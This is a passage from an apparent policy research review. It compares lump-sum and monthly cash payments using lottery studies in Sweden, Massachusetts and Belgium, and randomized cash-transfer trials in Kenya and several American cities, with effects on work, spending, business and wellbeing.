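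The $15,000 payments had no substantial effect on work, although they nearly matched the recipients' previous average earnings of $16,000 a year, counting those with no earnings. Some evidence even suggested that people without earnings before the win were more likely to work after a small prize. The $80,000 payments reduced hours, earnings and the share of people working. Because the study had only 93 winners of modest prizes, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

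The Massachusetts groups were also less alike than lottery groups should be. The season-ticket holders were older and better educated than the winners of major prizes, and fewer than half of those the researchers contacted replied. Imbens and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they considered the comparison between winners of large and modest prizes cleaner. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American research, including the later published version of this study, used measures that understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth. When they applied the same measures to their own data, they got estimates similar to the earlier ones.

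### Comparing the Swedish and Massachusetts results

Massachusetts paid all its major prizes as streams, while almost two thirds of the Swedish prize money came as lump sums, so comparing the two gives another rough test of the effect of the form of payment. Cesarini and colleagues compared them by putting their own results into the model used by Imbens and colleagues. At an interest rate of 2%, the marginal propensity to earn was −0.13 in Sweden and −0.14 in Massachusetts. At the 10% rate that Imbens and colleagues had assumed, the Swedish figure was −0.05, while the published Massachusetts figure was −0.11.

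The gap arises because a higher interest rate makes a lump sum equivalent to a larger yearly income. At 2%, $100,000 can pay about $6,100 a year for twenty years, and at 10% it can pay about $11,700. If a lump-sum winner earns $1,000 less a year, the drop is 16% of the yearly income from the prize at 2% and 9% at 10%. The Massachusetts prizes needed no such conversion because they were already paid in yearly instalments.

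Lump sums and streams therefore have nearly the same effect on work if winners discount future payments as Swedish savers would. If winners discount them at 10%, streams discourage work about twice as much as lump sums of equal value. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within Triss because the two studies differ in country, period and method. Both comparisons depend on the rate at which winners discount their own future payments, which is unknown.

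### An income for life in Belgium

The Belgian lottery game Win for Life pays its winners a monthly income until they die. This is closer to a basic income than the Swedish or Massachusetts prizes, but the evidence about it is much weaker. For *An unconditional basic income and labor supply*, Marx and Peeters (2008) sent a short questionnaire to all 189 winners in March 2004, between six months and six years after their wins, and 84 replied. The prize was then €1,000 a month, free of tax but not adjusted for inflation. At 2% inflation, it would buy a third less after twenty years.

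The researchers left out people over 55 and looked at 66 households in which the winner or a partner had been working. In five of them, somebody had since stopped working. Only one of the five, a 45-year-old nurse who wanted more time with her children, was known to have stopped because of the prize. In four other households, somebody had cut their hours because of the prize. Nobody had become self-employed or invested in a friend's or relative's business.

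Many winners volunteered that the main effect was that they worried less about the future. A lump sum of the same value might have reassured them too, but they would have had to make it last.

Van Lancker, Laenen and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income in Belgium*, repeated the exercise twenty years later, when some winners received up to €2,000 a month. They had planned to link lottery records to official employment data and compare winners with other Belgians. This would have been a far stronger test, but they could not get privacy clearance. Instead, they sent a survey to 300 winners in September 2024, and 64 replied. Of these, 91% had kept working as before. Many of those who had cut their hours used the time to help others or to train, and some became self-employed.

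Neither Belgian survey had a comparison group, and winners who gave up work may have been more or less willing to reply than other winners. The samples are also too small to detect the effects found elsewhere. In Sweden, winning a million kronor lowered the share of winners in work by about two percentage points. Among 66 Belgian households, that would be one or two people, too few to distinguish from ordinary job changes. The surveys are still some evidence against the fear that a modest income for life would lead most people to stop working.

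### What winners did with the money

Lottery records offer some evidence on whether people waste large grants, the danger that Ackerman and Alstott called stakeblowing. Golosov and colleagues used two methods to estimate how American winners spread their prizes over time. In the first, they assumed that households divided the money evenly over the rest of their lives. In the second, they made no assumption about behaviour and worked backwards from the investment income on the winners' tax returns. If most winners had spent the money quickly, the second method would have shown far less income in later years than the first. The results were very similar, so the typical winner must have saved most of the prize.

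Among American winners, the quarter of households with the lowest incomes before winning used most of the yearly income to consume more, while the top quarter used more of it to work less. In Massachusetts, winners of large prizes spent more on cars and bought more expensive homes than winners of modest prizes. Their mortgages rose about as much as their home values, so the homes added little to their net wealth, but their overall savings still increased.

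*Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) reports that, in Swedish wealth records, each $100 won raised net wealth at the end of the year of the win by about $53. That suggests a marginal propensity to consume of at most 0.47 over an average of six months. The true figure was probably a good deal lower, because the records leave out cars, cash and gifts to relatives, and the sample included winners of monthly prizes who had yet to receive most of their money. Lindqvist and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Swedish winners put a substantial share of their prizes into financial assets, often choosing low-risk bonds over shares.

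Averages like these can hide a minority who lose everything. Lottery winners are also a poor guide to how 21-year-olds would use a capital grant, since the average winner was about 50 in both Sweden and Massachusetts. By that age, most people have chosen an occupation and had some practice managing money.

None of these studies compares spending from a lump sum with spending from a stream of equal value. A stream must limit early spending for at least some winners, but it is unknown how many of them would have spent a lump sum too fast.

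### Life satisfaction and happiness

In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won or missed a prize. They received 3,362 responses, a response rate of 69%. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that respondents would not tailor their answers to the win. The researchers also published their analysis plan before they received the data, which kept them from searching through many results for a striking one.

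For each $100,000 won, overall life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances was 0.067 standard deviations higher. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wealth seems to have improved how people judged their lives more than how they felt from day to day.

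A $100,000 prize is worth only about $6,000 a year if the winner spreads it over twenty years, so these effects are larger than they sound. The gain in life satisfaction was about as large as the usual gap between Swedish households whose annual incomes differ by that amount. For happiness and mental health, the effect was about a third of the usual gap.

The gain in life satisfaction did not fade over the years the survey covered. This contradicts the popular belief that winners soon return to their old level of contentment, which comes in large part from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and two colleagues. They compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness. Lindqvist and colleagues converted that result to their own scale and got an effect of 0.014 per $100,000, almost the same as their own estimate for happiness.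 The 1978 finding may well have been right about happiness, but it is weak evidence about life satisfaction.

Lindqvist and colleagues separated monthly winners from lump-sum winners and found clear gains only among the lump-sum winners. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for overall life satisfaction. If monthly payments helped people with weak self-control to spread their spending, the monthly winners should have gained more.

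This is weak evidence for several reasons. The researchers made twenty comparisons between subgroups and found two significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one. Only 378 monthly winners replied, compared with 2,055 lump-sum winners. The monthly prizes were worth about $417,000 on average, and the lump sums about $42,000. Every monthly prize was worth at least $100,000, so the monthly estimate comes from comparing large prizes with very large ones, where an extra dollar probably adds less satisfaction.

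That last point may explain only part of the difference. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of lifetime income, the last dollar of a $400,000 prize still adds about three quarters as much as the first for a typical household in the survey. Some streams had also ended by the time of the survey in 2016, including any ten-year prize won before 2006, and losing a familiar income may be unpleasant even for people who knew the end date. The Swedish results therefore don't support the claim that streams make people more content, and they only weakly support the opposite claim.

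### How a prize differs from a public payment

A lottery prize makes the winner richer relative to their neighbours, who would also be paid under a public dividend. Lindqvist and colleagues note that a prize raises both absolute and relative wealth, so their survey cannot show which of the two makes people more satisfied. If the effect comes mainly from relative wealth, an equal payment to everyone would raise life satisfaction less than a prize of the same size. Paying everyone could also change wages, prices and attitudes to work, which a handful of lottery winners cannot do.

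How a payment is funded can also affect how much people work. Marx and Peeters imagine a single woman who earns €2,500 a month and pays half of it in tax. A Win for Life prize raises her monthly income after tax by €1,000. Suppose she instead receives a basic income of €613, the level of Belgian social assistance in 2005, and the government raises the tax rate to 60% to pay for it. Her income then rises by only €363, and she keeps €40 of each extra €100 she earns instead of €50. The smaller gain gives her less reason to cut her hours than the prize does, but the higher tax rate adds a reason that the prize doesn't. Lottery studies measure only the response to the extra income, so they are a better guide to a dividend from company shares than to one funded by taxes on wages.

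Lottery winners do not know in advance that they will receive money. People who expect a grant at 21 could save less beforehand, borrow against it or delay a training course until it arrives, and their parents could save less for them. Workers who expect a dividend to begin in five years might cut their hours before it starts. Lottery studies start measuring at the win, so they do not capture these early responses. An expected lump sum may therefore have effects that even a very large lottery prize does not.

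Finally, winners of monthly prizes have little reason to fear that the payments will stop early. People who doubt that a public dividend will continue would probably be slower to give up work because of it. The similar responses to lump sums and monthly payments in Sweden are therefore evidence only about streams that people trust.

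## Randomized cash trials in low-income countries

The winners in the Swedish lottery studies were mostly middle-aged and lived in a rich country with a working banking system. In poor countries, aid charities have randomly assigned people to receive lump sums or regular payments. The largest such trial is the one in rural Kenya that Banerjee and colleagues interpreted with their model of saving up for an investment. It covers 295 villages in Siaya and Bomet, two of the country's poorer counties, where 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the year before the trial.

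### How the Kenya trial compares the forms

The researchers assigned whole villages, with an average of 118 adults each, to one of four groups. GiveDirectly paid each adult the twelve-year stream of $22.50 a month in 44 villages, the two-year stream in 80 and the lump sum of about $500 in 71. It paid nothing in the 100 control villages. Payments began in the first half of 2018, and the main survey ran from October 2019 to January 2020. Interviewers reached 97% of the sampled households and counted 9,850 shops and other non-farm businesses in and around the villages.

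Only the lump sum and the two-year stream are equal in value. The twelve-year stream is worth about four times as much, or $2,100 per adult at a discount rate of 8%. By the time of the survey, however, GiveDirectly had paid similar amounts to all three groups, about $56,000 per village for each stream and about $62,000 per village for the lump sum. Comparing the two streams is also useful because their recipients had received identical monthly payments and differed only in how long they expected the payments to continue.

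The table shows how each group differed from the control villages. Parentheses mark effects that are not statistically significant at the 10% level. The trial's results, here and below, are in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices, so $500 at the exchange rate counts as $1,250. Payment sizes are in unadjusted dollars.

| Outcome | Control average | Twelve-year stream | Two-year stream | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
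| Enterprises per village, including farms | 73 | +14% | (+5%) | +20% |
| Net revenues of enterprises | – | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Household income per year, without transfers | $2,518 | (+20%) | +27% | +51% |
| Household hours worked per year | 2,752 | (+2%) | (+4%) | (+3%) |
| Food consumption per year | $3,823 | +10% | +10% | +6% |
| Household goods and savings | $1,432 | (+13%) | +32% | +28% |
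| Education spending per year | $566 | (+8%) | +14% | +18% |
| Adults at risk of depression | 47% | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |
| Rating of own life, 0 to 10 | 4.4 | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.21 |

Banerjee and colleagues designed the trial mainly to compare each form of payment with no payment, and did not expect it to be large enough to detect differences between the paid groups. A gap between two columns of the table therefore needs its own test. The p-value from that test is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two forms of payment had the same effect.

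### Businesses, work and income

The clearest difference is between the lump sum and the two-year stream. Compared with the control villages, business revenues were 72% higher under the lump sum and 15% higher under the two-year stream (p = 0.02). The lump-sum villages also had significantly more enterprises. The gap in net revenues (revenues minus costs other than the household's own labour) is less certain (p = 0.14).

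The twelve-year stream also did better than the two-year stream on all of these measures, but the gaps could be due to chance (p-values between 0.12 and 0.33). The lump sum and the twelve-year stream did not differ significantly on any of them. The $500 lump sum therefore did at least as much for local business in the first two years as the twelve-year stream, which was worth four times as much but was still mostly unpaid.

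Some of the lump sum's lead comes from the timing of the survey and from population growth. Lump-sum villages had received about 11% more money, far too little to explain the gap in revenues. But their residents had held all of it for almost two years, while stream recipients had held the average dollar for about half as long. A business started with savings from a stream may have been only a few months old at the time of the survey. The number of households in lump-sum villages also grew by 13%, and the village totals include newcomers' businesses.

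Almost all the growth was outside farming, mainly in small shops. Net revenues from non-farm businesses roughly doubled under the twelve-year stream and rose slightly more under the lump sum. They rose by 40% under the two-year stream, but this increase was not statistically significant.

None of the payments led households to work less overall, but recipients shifted from wage labour to their own businesses. Households on the twelve-year stream did about 100 fewer hours of wage labour a year (a 10% drop), mostly on other people's farms, and about 96 more hours in their own non-farm businesses. The two-year and lump-sum groups made a similar shift, although their reductions in wage work could be due to chance. Swedish and American lottery winners, by contrast, cut their total earnings. A Kenyan household that can now afford to stock a shop has a better use for its time, which may offset any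 wish for more leisure.

The short stream trailed the long one in business revenues but not in household income, which rose 27% for households on the two-year stream and 20% for those on the twelve-year stream. The difference comes from wages. Households on the long stream earned about $690 more a year from non-farm businesses but $280 less from wages, while households on the short stream earned about $220 more from businesses and $320 more from wages. These averages are imprecise because a few households earn far more than the rest. In the control group, average income is more than twice the median.

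The lump-sum group's 51% gain is the largest of the three, but even here the difference from the twelve-year stream group is borderline significant (p = 0.10).

### Food, durable goods and schooling

Households in all three groups ate more and better food. The increase was smallest in the lump-sum group, which is unsurprising because those households had received their last payment more than a year earlier. The differences between groups were not significant.

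Total consumption rose by 5% under the twelve-year stream, 7% under the lump sum and 8% under the two-year stream. The twelve-year group spent the least, although this difference could be due to chance. If people could borrow freely against future income, that group should have spent the most, because its promised payments were worth four times as much as those of the other groups.

Expectations about future payments seem to have affected how much households put into durable goods. Households on the two-year stream added about $460 to their household goods and savings, compared with about $190 for those on the twelve-year stream (p = 0.05), although both had received the same payments up to then. People who knew the money would soon stop apparently stored part of it in things they could keep, as one would expect where few households have a safe place for savings.

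The twelve-year group also paid more into rotating savings and credit associations, contributing $192 a year more than control households, whose average was $274. The increase was only $22 for the two-year group and $44 for the lump-sum group. Banerjee and colleagues treat this as some of their strongest evidence that people want to turn small payments into large ones. But the figures come from a telephone survey in autumn 2022 that asked about the previous three years, and for most of that time only the twelve-year group was still receiving money. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the other groups having less cash to contribute.

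Exam results were best under the lump sum. In the control villages, 57% of pupils who took the national exam at the end of primary school scored at least 250 marks. The share was eight percentage points higher under the lump sum, four points higher under the twelve-year stream and no higher under the two-year stream. Only the gap between the lump sum and the two-year stream was statistically significant. None of the payments changed how many years children spent in school. Children's height and weight for their age improved slightly, and only under the two-year stream. With this many outcomes, a few differences of this size would appear by chance.

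Recipients reported drinking about as much as people in control villages did, and they saw fewer of their neighbours drinking daily. These results do not support fears that people would spend the money on alcohol.

### Depression and life satisfaction

The lump sum did clearly worse than a stream only on mental health. On a standard questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 60, the control group averaged 16.4, just above the usual cut-off for being at risk. Scores fell by 2.0 points under the twelve-year stream, 1.7 under the two-year stream and 1.0 under the lump sum. The gap between the lump sum and the long stream was significant (p = 0.04), and the gap with the short stream was borderline (p = 0.10).

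Banerjee and colleagues suggest that lump-sum recipients worried more because they had put their money into businesses and had nothing further to fall back on. This would explain why the group with the largest gain in income had the smallest gain in mental health. Alternatively, people may feel better soon after receiving money. About nine in ten stream households had received a payment in the 40 days before the survey, and no lump-sum household had.

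The results for the two-year group favour the second explanation. Its members' payments were about to end, so they could expect almost as little future money from the programme as the lump-sum group. Yet their depression scores improved nearly as much as those of people who would be paid for ten more years. If security about the future were the main cause, the two streams should have differed more. The groups might have ranked differently in a survey in early 2018, just after the lump sums arrived.

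The ranking also depends on which survey question is used. When people rated their present life on a ladder from the worst possible to the best possible, all three groups moved up by a fifth of a step. On questions about life satisfaction, the two-year group had the clearest gains and the lump-sum group had no significant gains. Women reported less domestic violence in all three groups, but the drop was statistically significant only in the lump-sum group. So there is evidence that streams relieved symptoms of depression more than the lump sum did at the time of the survey, but much less evidence that they gave people better lives overall.

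### The pandemic and the years since

The main survey ended just before COVID-19 reached Kenya. In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) report that recipients still had modestly less hunger, sickness and depression than people in the control villages. They also made fewer hospital visits and cut back on social contact, though not on trade. However, they lost the extra income they had gained by starting non-farm businesses. The pandemic coincided with the lean season before harvest, so it may not have been the only cause.

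The loss shows a weakness in the case for lump sums. Recipients who invest their whole grant in a shop bear the risk that customers disappear, whereas people on a long stream can still count on the next payment. According to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, a summary from the research network that supported the follow-up, the long-term payments had the most durable effects during the crisis, though none of the payments fully made up for lost income. By then the two-year payments were ending or had ended, so the twelve-year group also had the advantage of still being paid.

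No results from a full survey round after 2020 appear to have been published by December 2026, and the twelve-year payments run until 2030. It is therefore unknown whether the lump-sum villages kept their lead or the long-stream villages overtook them as more payments arrived.

Some longer-term evidence covers lump sums alone. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme that gave groups of young people one-off grants of about $375 each. Recipients earned more than the control group for up to four years. After nine years the control group had largely caught up, but after twelve years, during the pandemic, men who had received grants were earning 22% more than men who had not. In an earlier GiveDirectly programme in Siaya, recipients were spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years after the grant. Those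 results are unpublished, and the charity has an interest in favourable ones. Lump sums can evidently have effects that last for years, but neither programme included a stream of equal value for comparison.

### What recipients choose and how they spend it

In an earlier Kenyan experiment, reported in *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor*, Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) also randomized the timing of payments, assigning some GiveDirectly recipients to a single payment and others to monthly instalments. Monthly payments were more likely to improve food security, and single payments were more likely to be spent on durable goods. In the later trial, the lump-sum group likewise had the smallest rise in food consumption, but households on the two-year stream bought at least as many durable goods as the lump-sum group. People on a two-year stream have time to save for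 a bed or a metal roof, which they may not manage during a shorter series of payments.

Recipients tend to prefer a lump sum. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2022), in *Customized cash transfers*, studied GiveDirectly households that could choose between a lump sum and smaller payments with the same present value. Banerjee and colleagues report that the households overwhelmingly chose the lump sum. This may be because saving and borrowing are both hard for them and many have something large to buy. It could also reflect impatience, or doubt that a charity would keep paying. The depression results are a reason not to treat the choice as conclusive proof of what is best for recipients, but the large gains in income suggest that many of them had good reasons for it.

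Smaller changes in the schedule can also affect spending. White and Basu (2016), in *Does the benefits schedule of cash assistance programs affect the purchase of temptation goods?*, studied a period when Peru's government paid a cash benefit every two months instead of every month. Families spent a larger share of their budgets on alcohol and sweets when payments were larger and less frequent, though the amounts were small. This is consistent with people finding it harder to resist spending a larger sum. The result is narrow because two months' benefit is still modest and will rarely buy a business or a roof. A grant large enough to change someone's occupation may encourage more planning than a doubled benefit does.

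### How typical the Kenyan results are

*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combines 115 studies of 72 randomized programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. It sorts the programmes into lump sums, streams still running when researchers measured the results, and streams that had ended. To put them on one scale, it divides the total paid by the number of months since the first payment, so a $1,200 lump sum paid a year earlier counts as $100 a month.

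On this scale, $100 a month raised monthly household consumption by about $84 for ongoing streams, $57 for completed streams and $42 for lump sums. Assets showed the opposite pattern. For each $100 paid in total, households held about $22 more in assets after a lump sum and $26 more after a completed stream, but only about $2 more during an ongoing stream, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Completed streams therefore resemble lump sums more than ongoing streams. Much of the apparent effect of payment form may come from comparing people who still receive money with people who no longer do. The Kenyan survey, for example, took place just before the two-year stream ended. Over the following year, its recipients may have become more like the lump-sum group, cutting their consumption and losing some of their advantage in mental health. Their businesses may also have caught up with those of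 the lump-sum group, although the model of Banerjee and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it, since the extra income would have stopped by then.

The evidence on completed streams is thin, with only four programmes providing estimates of total assets. The meta-analysis also compares different programmes in different countries, so the type of recipient or the local economy could explain some of the differences between forms of payment. The Kenyan trial measured fewer outcomes precisely, but its random assignment rules out these explanations.

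Crosta and colleagues found the Kenyan shift towards self-employment elsewhere too. Across the studies that report these outcomes, cash transfers lowered the share of people in wage work by about 12 percentage points and raised the share in non-wage work by about 15 points. Lump sums raised the share in non-wage work by 24 points, while streams had no clear effect. These figures come from few studies, but they agree with the Kenyan finding that lump sums are especially good at getting businesses started.

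Crosta and colleagues found less support for the idea that a payment has to exceed some threshold before people can invest. If large purchases were the main obstacle, bigger grants should do more good per dollar, at least up to a point. Instead, the effects of lump sums were roughly proportional to their size. They call this a weak test because thresholds probably differ between households. One family may need $200 for a sewing machine and another $2,000 for a motorcycle, and averaging their results would hide the jump at each threshold.

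The effect of ongoing streams on consumption seems to grow over time. For each $100 paid, it was about $60 a month in the first 18 months and about $101 after that. An increase larger than the payment would mean that households had begun to earn returns on money they had invested, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a smaller effect. An early survey may therefore understate the eventual benefits of a long stream, which is another reason to wait for later results before ranking the Kenyan lump sum above the twelve-year stream.

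#### Wellbeing in other trials

Meta-analyses differ on whether the payment schedule affects psychological wellbeing. Crosta and colleagues found that ongoing streams improved it by 1.1 standard deviations for each $100 a month, or 0.8 excluding an unusually successful programme in Zambia. At the typical payment in their sample, about $29 a month, the lower estimate would imply a gain of roughly 0.2. Lump sums and streams that had ended had effects close to zero. Romero et al. (2021) found no difference between lump sums and instalments in their meta-analysis of psychological effects.

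The results may differ because comparing lump sums with all instalments mixes people who are still receiving money with people who are not. If the benefit depends on continuing payments, including completed streams would shrink the measured average benefit. The two teams also used different samples and measures, which may be the simpler explanation.

A third review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022), bears only indirectly on the comparison between lump sums and steady streams. It estimated that after two years on average, transfers raised subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. Larger payments had larger effects. The 2020 preprint, *The impact of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing and mental health*, included ten studies of lump sums among its 37, but it mainly tested whether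 effects varied with the size of the payment, the time since it began and whether it came with conditions. The estimated effect shrank by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Such a decline would make lump sums look less effective in any survey held long after the payment, even if both forms did the same total good.

### Which mechanisms could carry over to rich countries

Lump sums help businesses more than streams do mainly when people lack access to credit. People who could borrow and save freely should have invested as much under the two-year stream as under the lump sum. The twelve-year group could in principle have borrowed against payments worth $2,100 an adult, yet its household debts did not rise. In the control villages, the average household owed less than a month's consumption. A worker in a rich country with a good credit record who needs $5,000 for tools can usually get a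 loan, so the form of payment matters less.

Receiving the money as a lump sum would still matter to people in rich countries who have neither savings nor affordable credit. They are more likely to need a car, a rental deposit or a training course than stock for a village shop, and the Kenyan trial provides no estimate of the return on those purchases. Self-employment is also less common in rich countries. Swedish lottery winners received far more money than the Kenyan recipients but were slightly less likely than other players to run a business.

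In Kenya, two groups that had received the same payments so far differed in how many durable goods they bought and how much they earned from wages, apparently because one group expected the payments to continue. Such a difference could arise even if both groups were able to borrow, because the payments promised to one would still be worth about four times those promised to the other. Banerjee and colleagues therefore warn against using short pilots to predict the effects of long-term payments. The same warning applies to a two-year trial in an American city, where participants know they will soon need their old jobs again.

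It is harder to tell whether the relief from depression would carry over to richer countries. People anywhere could plausibly worry about making a lump sum last, or take comfort from a payment that arrived last week. But Romero et al. found smaller psychological effects in high-income countries (0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 in poorer ones), partly because the programmes differed. The Swedish lottery evidence favours lump sums, since only lump-sum winners showed clear gains in life satisfaction. The two results can both be right, because the lottery winners were surveyed years after their prize and had far more money to begin with.

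## Trials and payment schedules in rich countries

Since 2021, trials in Denver, Newark, Compton (near Los Angeles) and the state of Georgia have given randomly chosen groups of people the same total on different schedules. They are the closest rich-country equivalent to the Kenyan comparison, although none paid a group everything at once. The lump sum was just over half the total in Denver and about a fifth in Georgia. In Compton and Newark, the less frequent schedule consisted of larger payments every three or six months.

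### Homeless adults in Denver

The Denver Basic Income Project enrolled 807 homeless adults through 19 local agencies in late 2022 and early 2023. One group received $1,000 a month for a year. Another received $6,500 at enrolment and then $500 a month for eleven months, for the same total of $12,000. The comparison group received $50 a month, or $600 in all. The project offered everyone a phone or a small stipend for using their own. It did not admit people with severe, untreated mental illness or addiction.

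In the *Denver Basic Income Project Year One Evaluation Report*, Brisson, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) compared participants' answers at enrolment with their answers ten months later. By then, the monthly group had received about $10,000 and the lump-sum group about $11,000. The table shows the results. The housing shares in the first row come from a breakdown by group in the Denver newspaper Westword.

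| Outcome | $1,000 a month | $6,500, then $500 a month | $50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| In own house or apartment at ten months | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Same, among people unsheltered at the start | 43% | 25% | 28% |
| Any night unsheltered in the past week, at ten months | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Full-time work, start and ten months | 18%, 23% | 24%, 37% | 26%, 21% |
| Part-time work, start and ten months | 34%, 29% | 17%, 20% | 30%, 21% |
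| People who answered the ten-month survey | 140 | 114 | 142 |

At the start, 6% to 12% of each group had a home of their own. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the experiment "led to twice as many people in stable housing", but the share roughly doubled even in the group that received $50 a month, which does not pay rent in Denver. David Anderson, a consultant on evidence-based policy, argues in Westword's *Learning the Right Lessons From the Denver Basic Income Project* that most of these people would have found housing within ten months anyway. Almost two thirds of homeless people in Colorado in 2022 were not chronically homeless, and the project recruited people already in touch with an agency. One woman in the lump-sum group told Elaine Tassy, a Colorado public radio reporter, that she had moved into her apartment on a federal rent voucher and had not needed the project's money for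 a deposit (Tassy, *These Coloradans experiencing homelessness were given different sums of money*).

The phone, the $50 and the researchers' attention may also have helped all three groups. A woman on $50 a month told Tassy that the interviews had meant more to her than the money. Without a group that received nothing, nobody can say how much of the improvement the project caused.

The trial can still estimate the effect of the extra $11,400, but not precisely. With about 140 people in each group, a gap of one percentage point between the monthly group and the $50 group has a margin of error of plus or minus about 12 points. The larger payments could therefore have done nothing, or they could have raised the share in housing by a worthwhile ten percentage points or so. Half of the people enrolled did not answer the ten-month survey, and those still sleeping outside were probably the hardest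 to reach.

The comparison between the two $12,000 schedules does not depend on the $50 group. Overall, the two did about equally well on housing. Monthly payments look better among people who began the trial unsheltered, a result that *Twelve Month Outcomes of Guaranteed Income Program for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Calhoun, Brisson and Traver, 2025) highlights. But only about a fifth of participants started out unsheltered, or roughly 25 people in each group, so the 18-point gap could easily have arisen by chance.

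The employment results, by contrast, favor the lump sum. Full-time employment rose by 13 percentage points in the lump-sum group and 5 points in the monthly group, and fell by 5 points in the $50 group. A lump sum could plausibly help someone into a job by paying for a car repair or work clothes. But among people who answered both surveys, 34% of the monthly group had part-time jobs at the start, compared with 17% of the lump-sum group. Random assignment should have made those shares similar, so the gap suggests that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. The rise in full-time work may partly reflect who remained in the study. Still, it is evidence against the fear that receiving $6,500 at once would lead homeless people to stop looking for work.

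None of the groups reported less stress and anxiety after ten months than at the start.

After a two-month pause, the project paid participants for six more months. Brisson (2026), in *24-Month Financial Impacts from the Denver Basic Income Project*, found no significant differences in financial wellbeing between the groups two years after enrolment. At the peak, more than 60% of people in the two better-paid groups could pay their bills, but only 35% could once the payments had ended. This later follow-up provides little evidence about the form of payment because, according to Tassy, the lump-sum group had moved to $1,000 a month in the second year.

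### Larger payments less often

The Compton trial varied only the frequency of payment. Its organisers offered 695 low-income households an average of about $450 a month for two years, and another 1,402 households served as controls. Half of the recipients received payments twice a month and half once a quarter, so a typical quarterly payment was around $1,350. The two schedules differed in present value by less than 1%.

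*The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a difference between twice-monthly and quarterly payments on only one of its main outcomes after eighteen months. Food security was 0.11 standard deviations above the control group's level with twice-monthly payments and 0.10 below it with quarterly payments, a gap significant only at the 10% level. The trial detected no difference between the schedules in their effects on hours worked, income, spending or psychological wellbeing. But with fewer than 190 survey responses in each group, it was too small to detect a difference of four hours' work a week, or of a fifth of a standard deviation in wellbeing.

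In Kenya, Haushofer and Shapiro found that single payments led to more spending on durable goods. In Compton, by contrast, households paid twice a month owned cars worth about $4,300 more than the control group's, and the difference from the quarterly group was highly significant. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to credit. A Kenyan family has to save the whole price of a metal roof, while an American family can buy a car with a down payment and monthly instalments, which a steady payment fits better than a quarterly one. The twice-monthly group also owed $1,074 less on credit cards than the control group and had run down its bank balances and other savings by $469, perhaps for down payments. The researchers had not named these outcomes in advance as their main tests, so the explanation needs confirming elsewhere. If it holds, access to credit can reverse the advantage of lump sums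 for large purchases.

Newark gave 200 low-income residents $250 twice a month and another 200 residents $3,000 twice a year, both for two years. A control group of 478 people received nothing. Tandon, West and colleagues (2025) found in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies* that the twice-monthly group reported better food security than the controls at every survey during the programme. This group also scored about one point lower than the controls on a 10-to-50 scale of psychological distress for most of the first eighteen months. The group paid twice a year showed neither benefit, and reported more stress than the controls at twelve months and again six months after the payments ended. But it was more likely than the controls to have over $500 in savings in the first eighteen months. In interviews, people on the steady payments talked about groceries and bills, while people on the larger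 ones talked about car repairs, deposits and paying bills ahead. One mother used her first $3,000 to move her children out of a domestic violence shelter.

Tandon and colleagues compared each paid group with the controls, not with the other paid group, which can make the effects of the two schedules look more different than they were. At eighteen months, for instance, 10.5% of people in each paid group had savings above $500. The result was statistically significant for the group paid twice a year because only 4% of its members had started with that much, compared with 10% of the other group. The surveys, like the $3,000 payments, came every six months, so they always reached those recipients at about the same point in the payment cycle. Their answers about food and stress might have been better just after a payment.

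Neither Newark schedule had a clear effect on employment. When the payments stopped, both groups reported lower financial wellbeing than people who had never received them.

The Georgia programme, called In Her Hands, paid 654 women with low incomes $20,400 each over two years. Half received $850 a month, and the other half received $4,300 in the first month and $700 a month after that, according to Appalachian State University (2024), which evaluated the programme. After a year, both groups had fewer evictions and less trouble with bills than unsuccessful applicants, but did not differ significantly from each other.

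GiveDirectly's *Which U.S. cash programs work the best?* (2024) suggests that the lump sum was too small for women who owed about $35,500 on average. The schedules differed only in that $3,450 was moved from later months into the first. The evaluators also think that women reached the same goals in different ways, such as buying a car outright or financing it over two years. This fits what happened in Compton.

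These trials' findings on food are the most consistent with each other and with Haushofer and Shapiro's Kenyan results. Frequent payments seem to protect people from running short between payments. None of the four trials found a reliable difference in work between schedules.

### Monthly payments over two or three years

Larger trials of a single form of payment give more precise estimates. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran the biggest American one. It chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and 2,000 others, the comparison group, to receive $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their labour market participation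 rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on any other activity.

Balakrishnan and colleagues cite a fall of $210 a month in household income, excluding the payments. Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, so the marginal propensity to earn was about −0.22. In Compton, income fell by $333 a month on payments of $450, which gives −0.74. That estimate is very imprecise, and part of the fall came from benefits and other household members' income, but the response is still large. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that average hours in Compton did not fall.

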